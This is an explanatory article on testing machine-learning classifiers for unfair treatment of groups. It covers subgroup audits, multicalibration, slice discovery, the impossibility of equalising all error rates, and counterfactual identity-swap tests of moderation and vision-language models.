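A classifier can look fair on every attribute separately and still be very unfair to combinations of them. Suppose there are 100 innocent people in each of four groups:

| Wrongly flagged | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 | 0 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| White | 0 | 20 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Both | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

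Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) called this fairness gerrymandering and designed an audit for it in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Checking every combination is often impractical. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) list typical survey categories in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. Combining six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations already gives 2,520 groups.

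The audit by Kearns and colleagues instead trains a second program to find the worst group. When the overall false positive rate is 10%, the audit assigns a score of 0.9 to each innocent person who was wrongly flagged and −0.1 to each who wasn't. The second program then looks for a simple rule, based on attributes such as race and sex, that selects the group with the highest total score. Among innocent Black men, 20 were wrongly flagged and 80 weren't, so their total is 20 × 0.9 − 80 × 0.1 = 10. Dividing by all 400 people gives 0.025, which equals the group's share of the population (25%) times its excess false positive rate (10 points).

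A training program repairs the classifier by retraining it with a larger penalty for errors on the group the audit found. The audit then searches again, and the two programs alternate until no group exceeds a limit. The final system picks at random from the classifiers produced along the way, so two identical applicants can get different answers. No fast method is guaranteed to find the worst group in every case, and in practice the search uses approximations that can miss it.

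Multiplying by the group's size also gives small groups less protection. A group that makes up 1% of the population and has an excess false positive rate of 50 points scores only 0.005, a fifth of the score for Black men in the example. Ferrara and colleagues repeat this objection from earlier critics. But some weighting by size is unavoidable if the audit covers every possible group. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) proves that no finite sample is enough to estimate the worst gap over all groups if every group counts equally, because a very badly treated group can always be too rare to appear in the data.

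*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015), which uses the Google Photos error as an example, describes a program that splits the population step by step, forming a tree. At each branch, it divides users by the attribute that gives the strongest link between a protected attribute and the classifier's output. When applied to a program that predicts hospital visits, it detected more errors on elderly people, especially those with certain existing conditions. The result is a plain description of a group, but the developer needs to know users' protected attributes or estimate them from other data.

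Whether a search finds a real gap can depend heavily on the statistical test it uses. *FairTree* (2026) compares two tests on simulated data. A permutation test, which shuffles people between groups to see how large a gap chance would produce, almost never detected moderate gaps that the other test often found. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit's output looks the same whether there is no gap, the group was too small to reveal one, or the test covered the wrong features.

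### Multicalibration

Calibration has a similar problem with overlapping groups, since scores can be right on average for women and for Black people but too low for Black women. In *Multicalibration* (2018), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues require the scores to be calibrated in every group from a large collection. In practice, for each group g and each narrow band of scores, the average score q must be within a small tolerance α of the share of people who turn out positive:

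$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y-q \mid \text{member of } g,\ \text{score in the band}\,\right]\right|\le\alpha$$

Here y is 1 for people who turn out positive and 0 for the rest. The algorithm starts with any classifier and searches for a group and score band that break the rule. If 30% of the Black women with scores near 20% turn out positive, the algorithm raises these women's scores by 10 points and searches again. A later correction for all women may partly undo this one, and the algorithm then corrects Black women's scores again.

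The process can't go on forever because every correction makes the scores more accurate. If a correction shifts the scores of a share s of the population by δ, the average squared error falls by sδ². That error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0. If every correction affects at least 1% of people and moves their scores by at least 0.05, there can be at most 40,000 corrections.

A labeller gave some photos a 0.2% chance of showing a person, but the chance was 9% for the dim ones. Multicalibration will find and correct this error if "dim photos" is in its collection of groups, but not if nobody included brightness among the attributes. The search also needs enough examples in each group and band, so a shortage of data limits it as it does any other subgroup test.

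### Failing groups that nobody named

Slice discovery methods look for groups of inputs, called slices, on which a classifier fails, without needing a list of attributes to search. One widely used method is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues published in 2022. For images, Domino first uses CLIP or a similar model to turn every test image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content have similar numbers. It then clusters images that have similar content, true labels and classifier predictions. A cluster might contain photos of people at concerts that the classifier mostly labels as animals. Finally, Domino compares the cluster with other images of the same class and looks for the phrase that best matches the difference, such as "a person in dim light".

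Researchers usually score these methods on failures they already know about. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes a common measure, precision at 10, which is the fraction of the ten images a method ranks as most typical of a slice that belong to the known failing group. When a method proposes several slices, only the best match for each known group counts, so 19 useless slices don't lower the score if the twentieth is right, even though a developer would have to look through all twenty.

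In the original tests, Domino correctly identified 36% of 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares four methods on a public benchmark with 886 settings. The paper's own method usually ranked first and Domino second. Such rankings help a developer choose a method, but they don't show how often that method would find an unknown failure in a real product.

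There are also doubts about how these methods are scored. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that a method may split one known group into several slices or merge several groups into one, which makes it hard to measure what share of the failures it found. Most papers therefore report precision instead. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that the field has no standard evaluation and that real failures come with no list of correct slices to check against. In one of its experiments, fixing one slice also improved performance on others that overlapped with it, so a list of ten slices may describe only two or three faults.

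Domino can only group images by differences that its image model, CLIP, picks up. CLIP gave dark-skinned people more non-human labels, so it may be least reliable for the people testers most want to protect. A slice that Domino reports is only a suspected weakness, which testers can check by collecting new photos of that kind and measuring the error rate.

### Why the error rates can't all be equal

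After identifying the subgroups, a team still has to decide which error rates to equalise. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and half of group A and a fifth of group B have a condition. In each group, a classifier misses 20% of the people who have the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
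| Other people flagged | 50 | 80 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 50 / 450 ≈ 11% | 80 / 240 ≈ 33% |

The first two error rates are equal, but a flag in group B is three times as likely to be wrong as one in group A. To bring B's false discovery rate down to A's while still catching 160 cases, the classifier could wrongly flag only 20 of the 800 healthy people in B. B's false positive rate would then be 2.5%, a quarter of A's.

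This happens with any numbers, because the three rates and the base rate p are tied together:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if two groups have the same false discovery and false negative rates but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives or catches no true cases. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, scores can't be calibrated in both groups and also have equal averages across the groups, both among true cases and among everyone else.

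In 48 runs on simulated patients, Roy and colleagues found that giving each group its own threshold narrowed the gap in error rates every time. Recalibrating each group's scores made the scores more accurate but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs.

The proofs followed the dispute over COMPAS, a program used by US courts that wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who does not regard unequal false positive rates as a measure of racial bias. The paper also argues that cutting false positives need not increase false negatives. This is consistent with the formula, which links the rates but allows a better classifier to lower all of them.

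### The costs behind a measure

The rates can't all be equal, so choosing which one to equalize means deciding whose interests matter most. Equal false positive rates protect innocent people in one group from being flagged more often than those in another, and equal false negative rates protect patients who need treatment from being missed more often in one group than in another. Equal false discovery rates mainly help the person who acts on a flag, such as an investigator, because a flag is then equally reliable for both groups.

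Wu and colleagues want designers to state the costs openly. They begin with a cost α for a false negative and β for a false positive, and minimise the total over all groups while keeping the false negative rates within a tolerance τ of each other:

$$\min\sum_i W_i\,(\alpha\,\text{FNR}_i+\beta\,\text{FPR}_i)\quad\text{with}\quad|\text{FNR}_i-\text{FNR}_j|\le\tau$$

W_i is group i's share of the population. A tolerance of 5 points, for example, makes a solution easier to find than exact equality does, and may allow fewer errors overall. But it could leave a group that already faces discrimination 5 points worse off, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

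Their own paper shows how easily an error can be left out or mislabeled. The final version of their formula leaves out false positives, so flagging everybody would again count as a perfect solution. In their credit example, wrongly refusing a loan is a false positive when they compare costs but a false negative when they discuss the tolerance. Writing "a refused applicant who would have repaid" in both places would prevent this mistake.

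### Equal rates and unequal harm

Even the right error rate counts every error of one kind equally. Suppose a photo labeller makes 50 errors per 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A they are all harmless, such as "chair", but in group B five of them are racial insults:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless errors | 50 | 45 |
| Insults | 0 | 5 |
| Error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Total cost, if an insult costs 100 and other errors cost 1 | 50 | 545 |

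Two groups can have the same error rate even when one suffers more harmful errors. Weighting each error by its harm reveals the difference, and so does counting harmful labels separately, which doesn't require precise weights. Testers can also give the same error more weight for a group it hurts more, such as a wrongly refused loan for families without savings. They need to know people's groups only in the test set, so the classifier doesn't have to guess anyone's race when it is in use.

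A classifier with equal error rates can also harm one group more by scanning it more often. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, deployed it mainly in disproportionately non-white communities. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 visits by customers of any race, but scans 500,000 visits by Black customers and 100,000 by white customers. It would wrongly flag Black customers 500 times and white customers 100 times. Testers can account for this by counting false flags per resident of each group as well as per scan, much as the British police test included results recalculated for the people police actually search for.

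The main objection to weighted totals is that they depend on disputed weights. If an insult has a weight of 1, the two groups in the table have equal totals, but if it has a weight of 1,000, group B's total is about 100 times group A's. An unweighted error rate is easier to agree on, but it amounts to giving an insult a weight of 1. If testers publish the number of errors of each kind next to the total, readers who reject the weight of 100 can recalculate the total with their own.

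## Testing by changing one attribute of the input

Counterfactual testing changes one attribute of an input, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the output changes. Subgroup testing instead compares different people's photos or comments, so a gap between two groups can come from anything that differs between them.

### The thermometer and the gun

In spring 2020, stations and airports began checking travellers with hand-held thermometers. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated systems, ran pictures of these thermometers through Google's image-labelling service for businesses. Kayser-Bril reports in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that the service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person.

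Those two pictures differed in more than skin colour. AlgorithmWatch therefore took one picture of a dark-skinned hand with a thermometer and put a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand. On 3 April the service labelled the original "gun" and the edited copy "monocular". (In a later article, Kayser-Bril gives the label for the lighter hand as "tool".)

By 6 April the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture. Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result unacceptable and apologised. She said Google had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher on bias at Delft University of Technology, tried several more images and thought the error might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias".

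The experiment proves that the overlay changed the label on this picture. It is weaker evidence that skin colour was the reason, because an overlay also flattens the shading and texture of a hand. Putting a dark overlay on the same hand would have tested whether this flattening affected the label. Hand-held thermometers were also rare in training photos, so several labels may have had similar scores, and almost any edit could have changed which one scored highest.

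To test for bias, one would edit many pictures and count the label changes in each direction. Suppose 22 pictures get the label "gun" in only one of their two versions. If the darker version gets the label in 12 cases and the lighter version in 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would arise by chance about once in 8,000 such experiments. Google's statement gave no such counts.

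### Swapping identity terms in text

Changing one attribute and nothing else is easier in text than in a photo. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a classifier that detects toxic comments, meaning ones rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. They trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

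The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of all comments were toxic, so roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Treating the word as a sign of toxicity therefore lowered the average loss, which had no extra penalty for flagging people who merely stated their identity.

To measure the problem, the researchers wrote harmless and hostile templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled the blanks with about 50 identity terms. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same templates, so any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves.

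They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. The differences between the terms' false positive rates shrank by 29% in total, and those between their false negative rates by 16%. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding 4,620 random passages brought no improvement. The loss function was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the data caused part of the problem, though most of the differences remained.

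Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, changed the loss as well. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. For each comment x, they replaced its identity term with others and averaged the change in the score f:

$$\text{gap}(x)=\text{average over swapped versions } x' \text{ of } |f(x)-f(x')|$$

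One of their remedies, called blindness, replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder. Another adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data. A third adds a penalty to the loss whenever a comment and its swapped version x′ get different raw scores g:

$$\text{total loss}=\sum_x \text{ordinary loss}(x)+\lambda\sum_x |g(x)-g(x')|$$

The setting λ determines how heavily a difference counts. These are the average gaps on short, harmless comments:

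| Training method | Terms used in training | Terms held out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty in the loss (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 |

All four classifiers ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about equally well, so the penalty barely reduced overall performance. But it protected mainly the terms on the researchers' list, so a group left off the list would have been nearly as exposed as before.

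A gap of zero also doesn't mean the classifier is right. The placeholder version gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score of 61%, so at a threshold of 50% it would have flagged both. The version with the penalty gave both 14%. An average gap also ignores the threshold, so a change from 2% to 12% counts as much as one from 45% to 55%, although only the second would get a harmless comment removed.

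Other researchers extended the method to new kinds of edits. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) swapped people's names and found that models had learned negative associations with some famous names. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, made such edits part of a general procedure for testing language software. It combines simple sentences that have known answers with edits that should not change the output and edits that should change it in a known direction. In a small user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

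### Counterfactual fairness in the causal sense

The term "counterfactual fairness" also has a stricter meaning, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced in 2017. Here the test changes the attribute and everything that depends on it. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat Y=y\mid X=x,A=a)=P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid X=x,A=a)$$

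The left side is the chance that the classifier gives output y to a person with attribute a and data x. The right side is the chance that it would have given y to the same person if the attribute had been a′ from the start. The two must be equal for everyone.

Suppose an employer screens applicants by years of experience, E, and women in this field lose two years on average to childcare. Let A be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let U stand for everything else that affects experience. The causal graph is

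$$A\rightarrow E\leftarrow U,\qquad E\rightarrow \hat Y,\qquad E=U-2A$$

A woman applies with 8 years of experience, so U = 8 + 2 = 10. If she had been a man, A would be 0 and she would have had 10 years. The table compares two possible screening rules.

| Rule for an interview | Change only "woman" to "man" on her CV | Recalculate her CV as if she had been a man |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 years | Rejected both times: passes | Rejected with 8 years, interviewed with 10: fails |
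| At least 9 years, with 2 added for women | Interviewed as a woman (8 + 2), rejected as a man (8): fails | Interviewed both times: passes |

Each rule passes the test that the other fails, so a company's claim that a classifier is "counterfactually fair" means little unless the company explains which test it used.

The causal test is also much harder to carry out, because the two-year figure comes from a model of society, not from the CV. An applicant who took no leave would get the wrong U. People can also disagree about whether the employer should compensate for the missing years, since experience may make someone better at the job. Garg and colleagues cite a later version of the definition that lets designers specify which uses of an attribute are acceptable. Here, designers might treat experience as fair to consider but not, for example, an employment gap in itself.

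### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Commercial services still react to identity terms years after researchers described the fault. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation services, from Google, Jigsaw, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used 34 pairs of neutral terms to compare words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, in about 25,700 sentence pairs made from Dixon's templates and 9,200 made from real posts.

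Most of the marginalised groups' terms got higher hate scores than their counterparts. In every service and on both sets of sentences, the bias was strongest against LGBTQ people. The word "gay" alone raised the score by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latino people usually got lower scores than "white". OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall. The tests ran in 2024, and the companies may have changed their services since.

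In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their makers have since replaced. Each test sentence combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a hateful phrase. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that the systems' results were more similar for groups defined by race, gender and sexual orientation than for those defined by education, class and personal interests. According to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies new study reveals*, several of the language models also flagged milder remarks about some groups than about others.

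This difference amounts to a difference in error costs. Suppose a system removes posts about one group when they have at least a 30% chance of being hateful, but removes posts about another group only when the chance is at least 60%. If a wrongful removal is equally bad for both groups, the expected-cost rule implies that missing an attack on the first group is 3.5 times as bad as missing one on the second. Facebook's engineers chose to weight attacks by severity, and a designer might defend such a ratio, but a language model can apply a ratio that nobody chose.

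*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes a September 2026 test of four newer models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The test used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 human-checked test cases. In HateCheck, 421 templates appear in identical form for seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, and the correct answer is the same for every group. The paper concludes that the models don't measure hatefulness in the same way for every group. Only 96 of the 421 templates are harmless, so a model that made no errors on those 96 for a given group could still have a false positive rate of about 3% for that group.

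HateCheck also contains 2,046 pairs of linked sentences, and in 600 of them the two sentences have different correct labels. A model that flagged everything would pass every identity swap but fail all 600 of these pairs. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the template method to chatbots' refusals, filling the same request with different groups to test whether a model's guardrails apply equally to them.

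### Swaps that should change the answer

Two comments that differ only in an identity term should sometimes get different scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" isn't. A classifier that has learned to ignore the term can't recognise an insult that depends on it. Garg and colleagues found 83 comments that the classifier trained with the strong penalty got wrong and the ordinary one got right. In 27 of these, the correct label depended on the identity term.

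The researchers tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where such cases should be rarer, but this didn't solve the problem. The average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned to represent nearly all identity terms in the same way. Restricting the test to harmless comments isn't fully reliable either, since a harmless reference to "black power" can become toxic when changed to "white power". CheckList's directional tests partly address this, because testers can require the score to rise when a swap produces an insult, though somebody still has to decide which swaps do.

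An identity swap can't detect when a classifier misjudges a reclaimed slur, because the right answer depends on who is speaking and to whom. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post. No system agreed with them reliably, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

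### Whether race can be varied alone

Some critics reject the idea of changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. Garg and colleagues summarise this argument and attribute it to the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. Most social scientists regard race as socially constructed, so it may make no sense to separate race from the circumstances that come with it. On this view, a Black man's schooling, neighbourhood and encounters with the police are part of what it means to be Black in his society. If you changed his race and kept those fixed, you would be describing somebody who doesn't exist.

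The researchers reply that they change words in a comment, not anyone's identity. This defends the input swap well, because replacing "gay" with "straight" is a definite operation that anyone can repeat, and a filter whose output changes as a result has a fault regardless of what race or sexuality is. The objection is a bigger problem for the causal definition, since using an equation such as E = U − 2A means assuming that one can describe a person apart from the attribute and then add it back.

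Changing only the stated race in a text can't establish that a classifier ignores race, because the classifier may still react to other signs of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text named their race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. Rewriting the sentences in another dialect revealed these judgements, which swapping the word "Black" for "white" would have missed.

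The dialect rewrite is a larger edit and harder to control, since the two versions can differ in tone as well as dialect. The training data may have contributed to the result. African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets, according to the same paper, partly because filters remove it disproportionately often.

### Faces edited by generative models

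Image generators can now change a face in a real photo and leave most of the scene unchanged, which an overlay could do only crudely. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photos of people in six occupations. They used a Google image model to make ten versions of each photo, covering five racial groups and two genders, and tried to keep the background, clothes, pose and lighting the same.

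In checks, 97.9% of the 480 pictures showed the intended race and gender. The researchers also tested whether changes in expression or framing could explain their results, and repeated one task with pictures from other editing software; the main patterns held. They concede that an edit can still alter a person's apparent age, hair or neckline, so they present their results as differences under this editing procedure, not as the effect of race alone.

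They then gave the pictures to five models that accept images and text. When the models had to choose which of two versions of a person earned more, they favoured men and rarely chose Black women. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching, they favoured women. The researchers asked each question twice, with the pictures in both orders, and discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. The models' recommended salaries also changed with the face, even when the written biography was identical, but the direction depended on the model and the job.

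The edits also helped separate the effect of the face from the effect of the rest of the picture. In an earlier test with ordinary photos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's salary guesses for Black people were about five times as far from its overall pattern of answers as they were with the edited faces. Differences in clothes and settings probably explain much of that gap. For education, however, its guesses for Black people were further from the overall pattern with the edited faces.

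An image generator can introduce its own learned associations into the test. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) raises this concern about methods that use generated images to reduce bias. For example, when Jung and colleagues edited photos of celebrities and other public figures to change each person's apparent sex, their software tended to remove make-up when it made a face more masculine.

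To remove bad edits, five people inspected every pair against a list of features such as facial hair and jawline. Only 374 of 1,352 pairs passed. Five other people then checked those 374 and judged that the sex had changed correctly in 97–99% of them, and that hair colour and smiles had stayed the same in 94–96%. The remaining pairs are therefore fairly trustworthy, but if the editing software fails more often on some kinds of face, the test will leave out more of those people.

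### When swap tests and subgroup tests disagree

Jung and colleagues used their edited faces to check whether classifiers that pass a swap test also have similar error rates for men and women. One classifier recognised blond hair, and the other recognised smiles. They trained each in three ways: normally, with edited copies added to the training data, and with a penalty for giving the two versions of a face different outputs.

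| Training method | Hair: labels changed by the edit | Hair: largest error gap between the sexes | Smiles: labels changed by the edit | Smiles: largest error gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Edited copies added | 4.7% | 44.7 points | 12.2% | 7.9 points |
| Penalty for different outputs | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 9.2% | 8.7 points |

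The penalty cut the number of changed labels by three-quarters for hair and half for smiles, yet the gaps in error rates grew. According to the researchers, this happened because a classifier can rely on a feature that correlates with sex but that the edit doesn't change, such as hair length. The output then stays the same when the software adds a beard, but real men and women still get different results. When the researchers trained the classifier to depend less on such features, it did better on both tests.

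An invented comment filter shows the same thing more simply. It flags every comment containing the word "terrorism". Suppose that word appears in 200 of 1,000 harmless comments about Muslims, many of them discussing the news, and in 20 of 1,000 harmless comments about Christians. Changing the religion named in a comment never changes the filter's decision, so the filter passes the swap test perfectly, but its false positive rate is ten times as high for comments about Muslims.

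Another filter flags comments that mention Muslims together with immigration, or Christians together with abortion. Each combination appears in 50 of the group's 1,000 comments, and neither topic comes up with the other religion. The two false positive rates are equal, but swapping the religion changes the result for every flagged comment:

| | Flags "terrorism" | Flags the two combinations |
|---|---|---|
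| Comments about Muslims wrongly flagged | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Comments about Christians wrongly flagged | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Results that change when the religion is swapped | 0 of 2,000 | 100 of 2,000 |

Both patterns also occur in real classifiers. The classifier that Garg and colleagues trained with the strong penalty had almost no swap gap, but the share of toxic comments it caught differed more between identity terms. The average difference rose from 8.2 to 11.2 percentage points, while the difference for harmless comments fell from 8.4 to 4.1. In their audit, Hartmann and colleagues expected the swap test to show a strong bias against Muslims in Google's service, because the service had extreme false positive rates for some groups. The test didn't find one, and they suspect that the service reacted to related words such as "Islam", which the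 test hadn't swapped.

A swap test doesn't need correct answers, so testers can run it when they don't trust the labels in their data. It also doesn't need information about the people who use the product. It identifies a cause more directly, since a changed output must come from the edit. But it can't measure how many people a fault affects, because that depends on how often real inputs contain the feature that triggers it. The filter that reacts to "terrorism" might do far more damage on a news site than on a cookery site.

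Testers can get some of the benefits of both by measuring error rates on sentences made from templates, as Dixon and colleagues did. These sentences have known answers and differ only in the identity term, but they are short and artificial, such as "I am a Buddhist person, ask me anything". Members of the same team later used real comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They had people mark which identities each comment mentioned, so that they could compare a classifier's scores across groups on the kind of text it would be used on.
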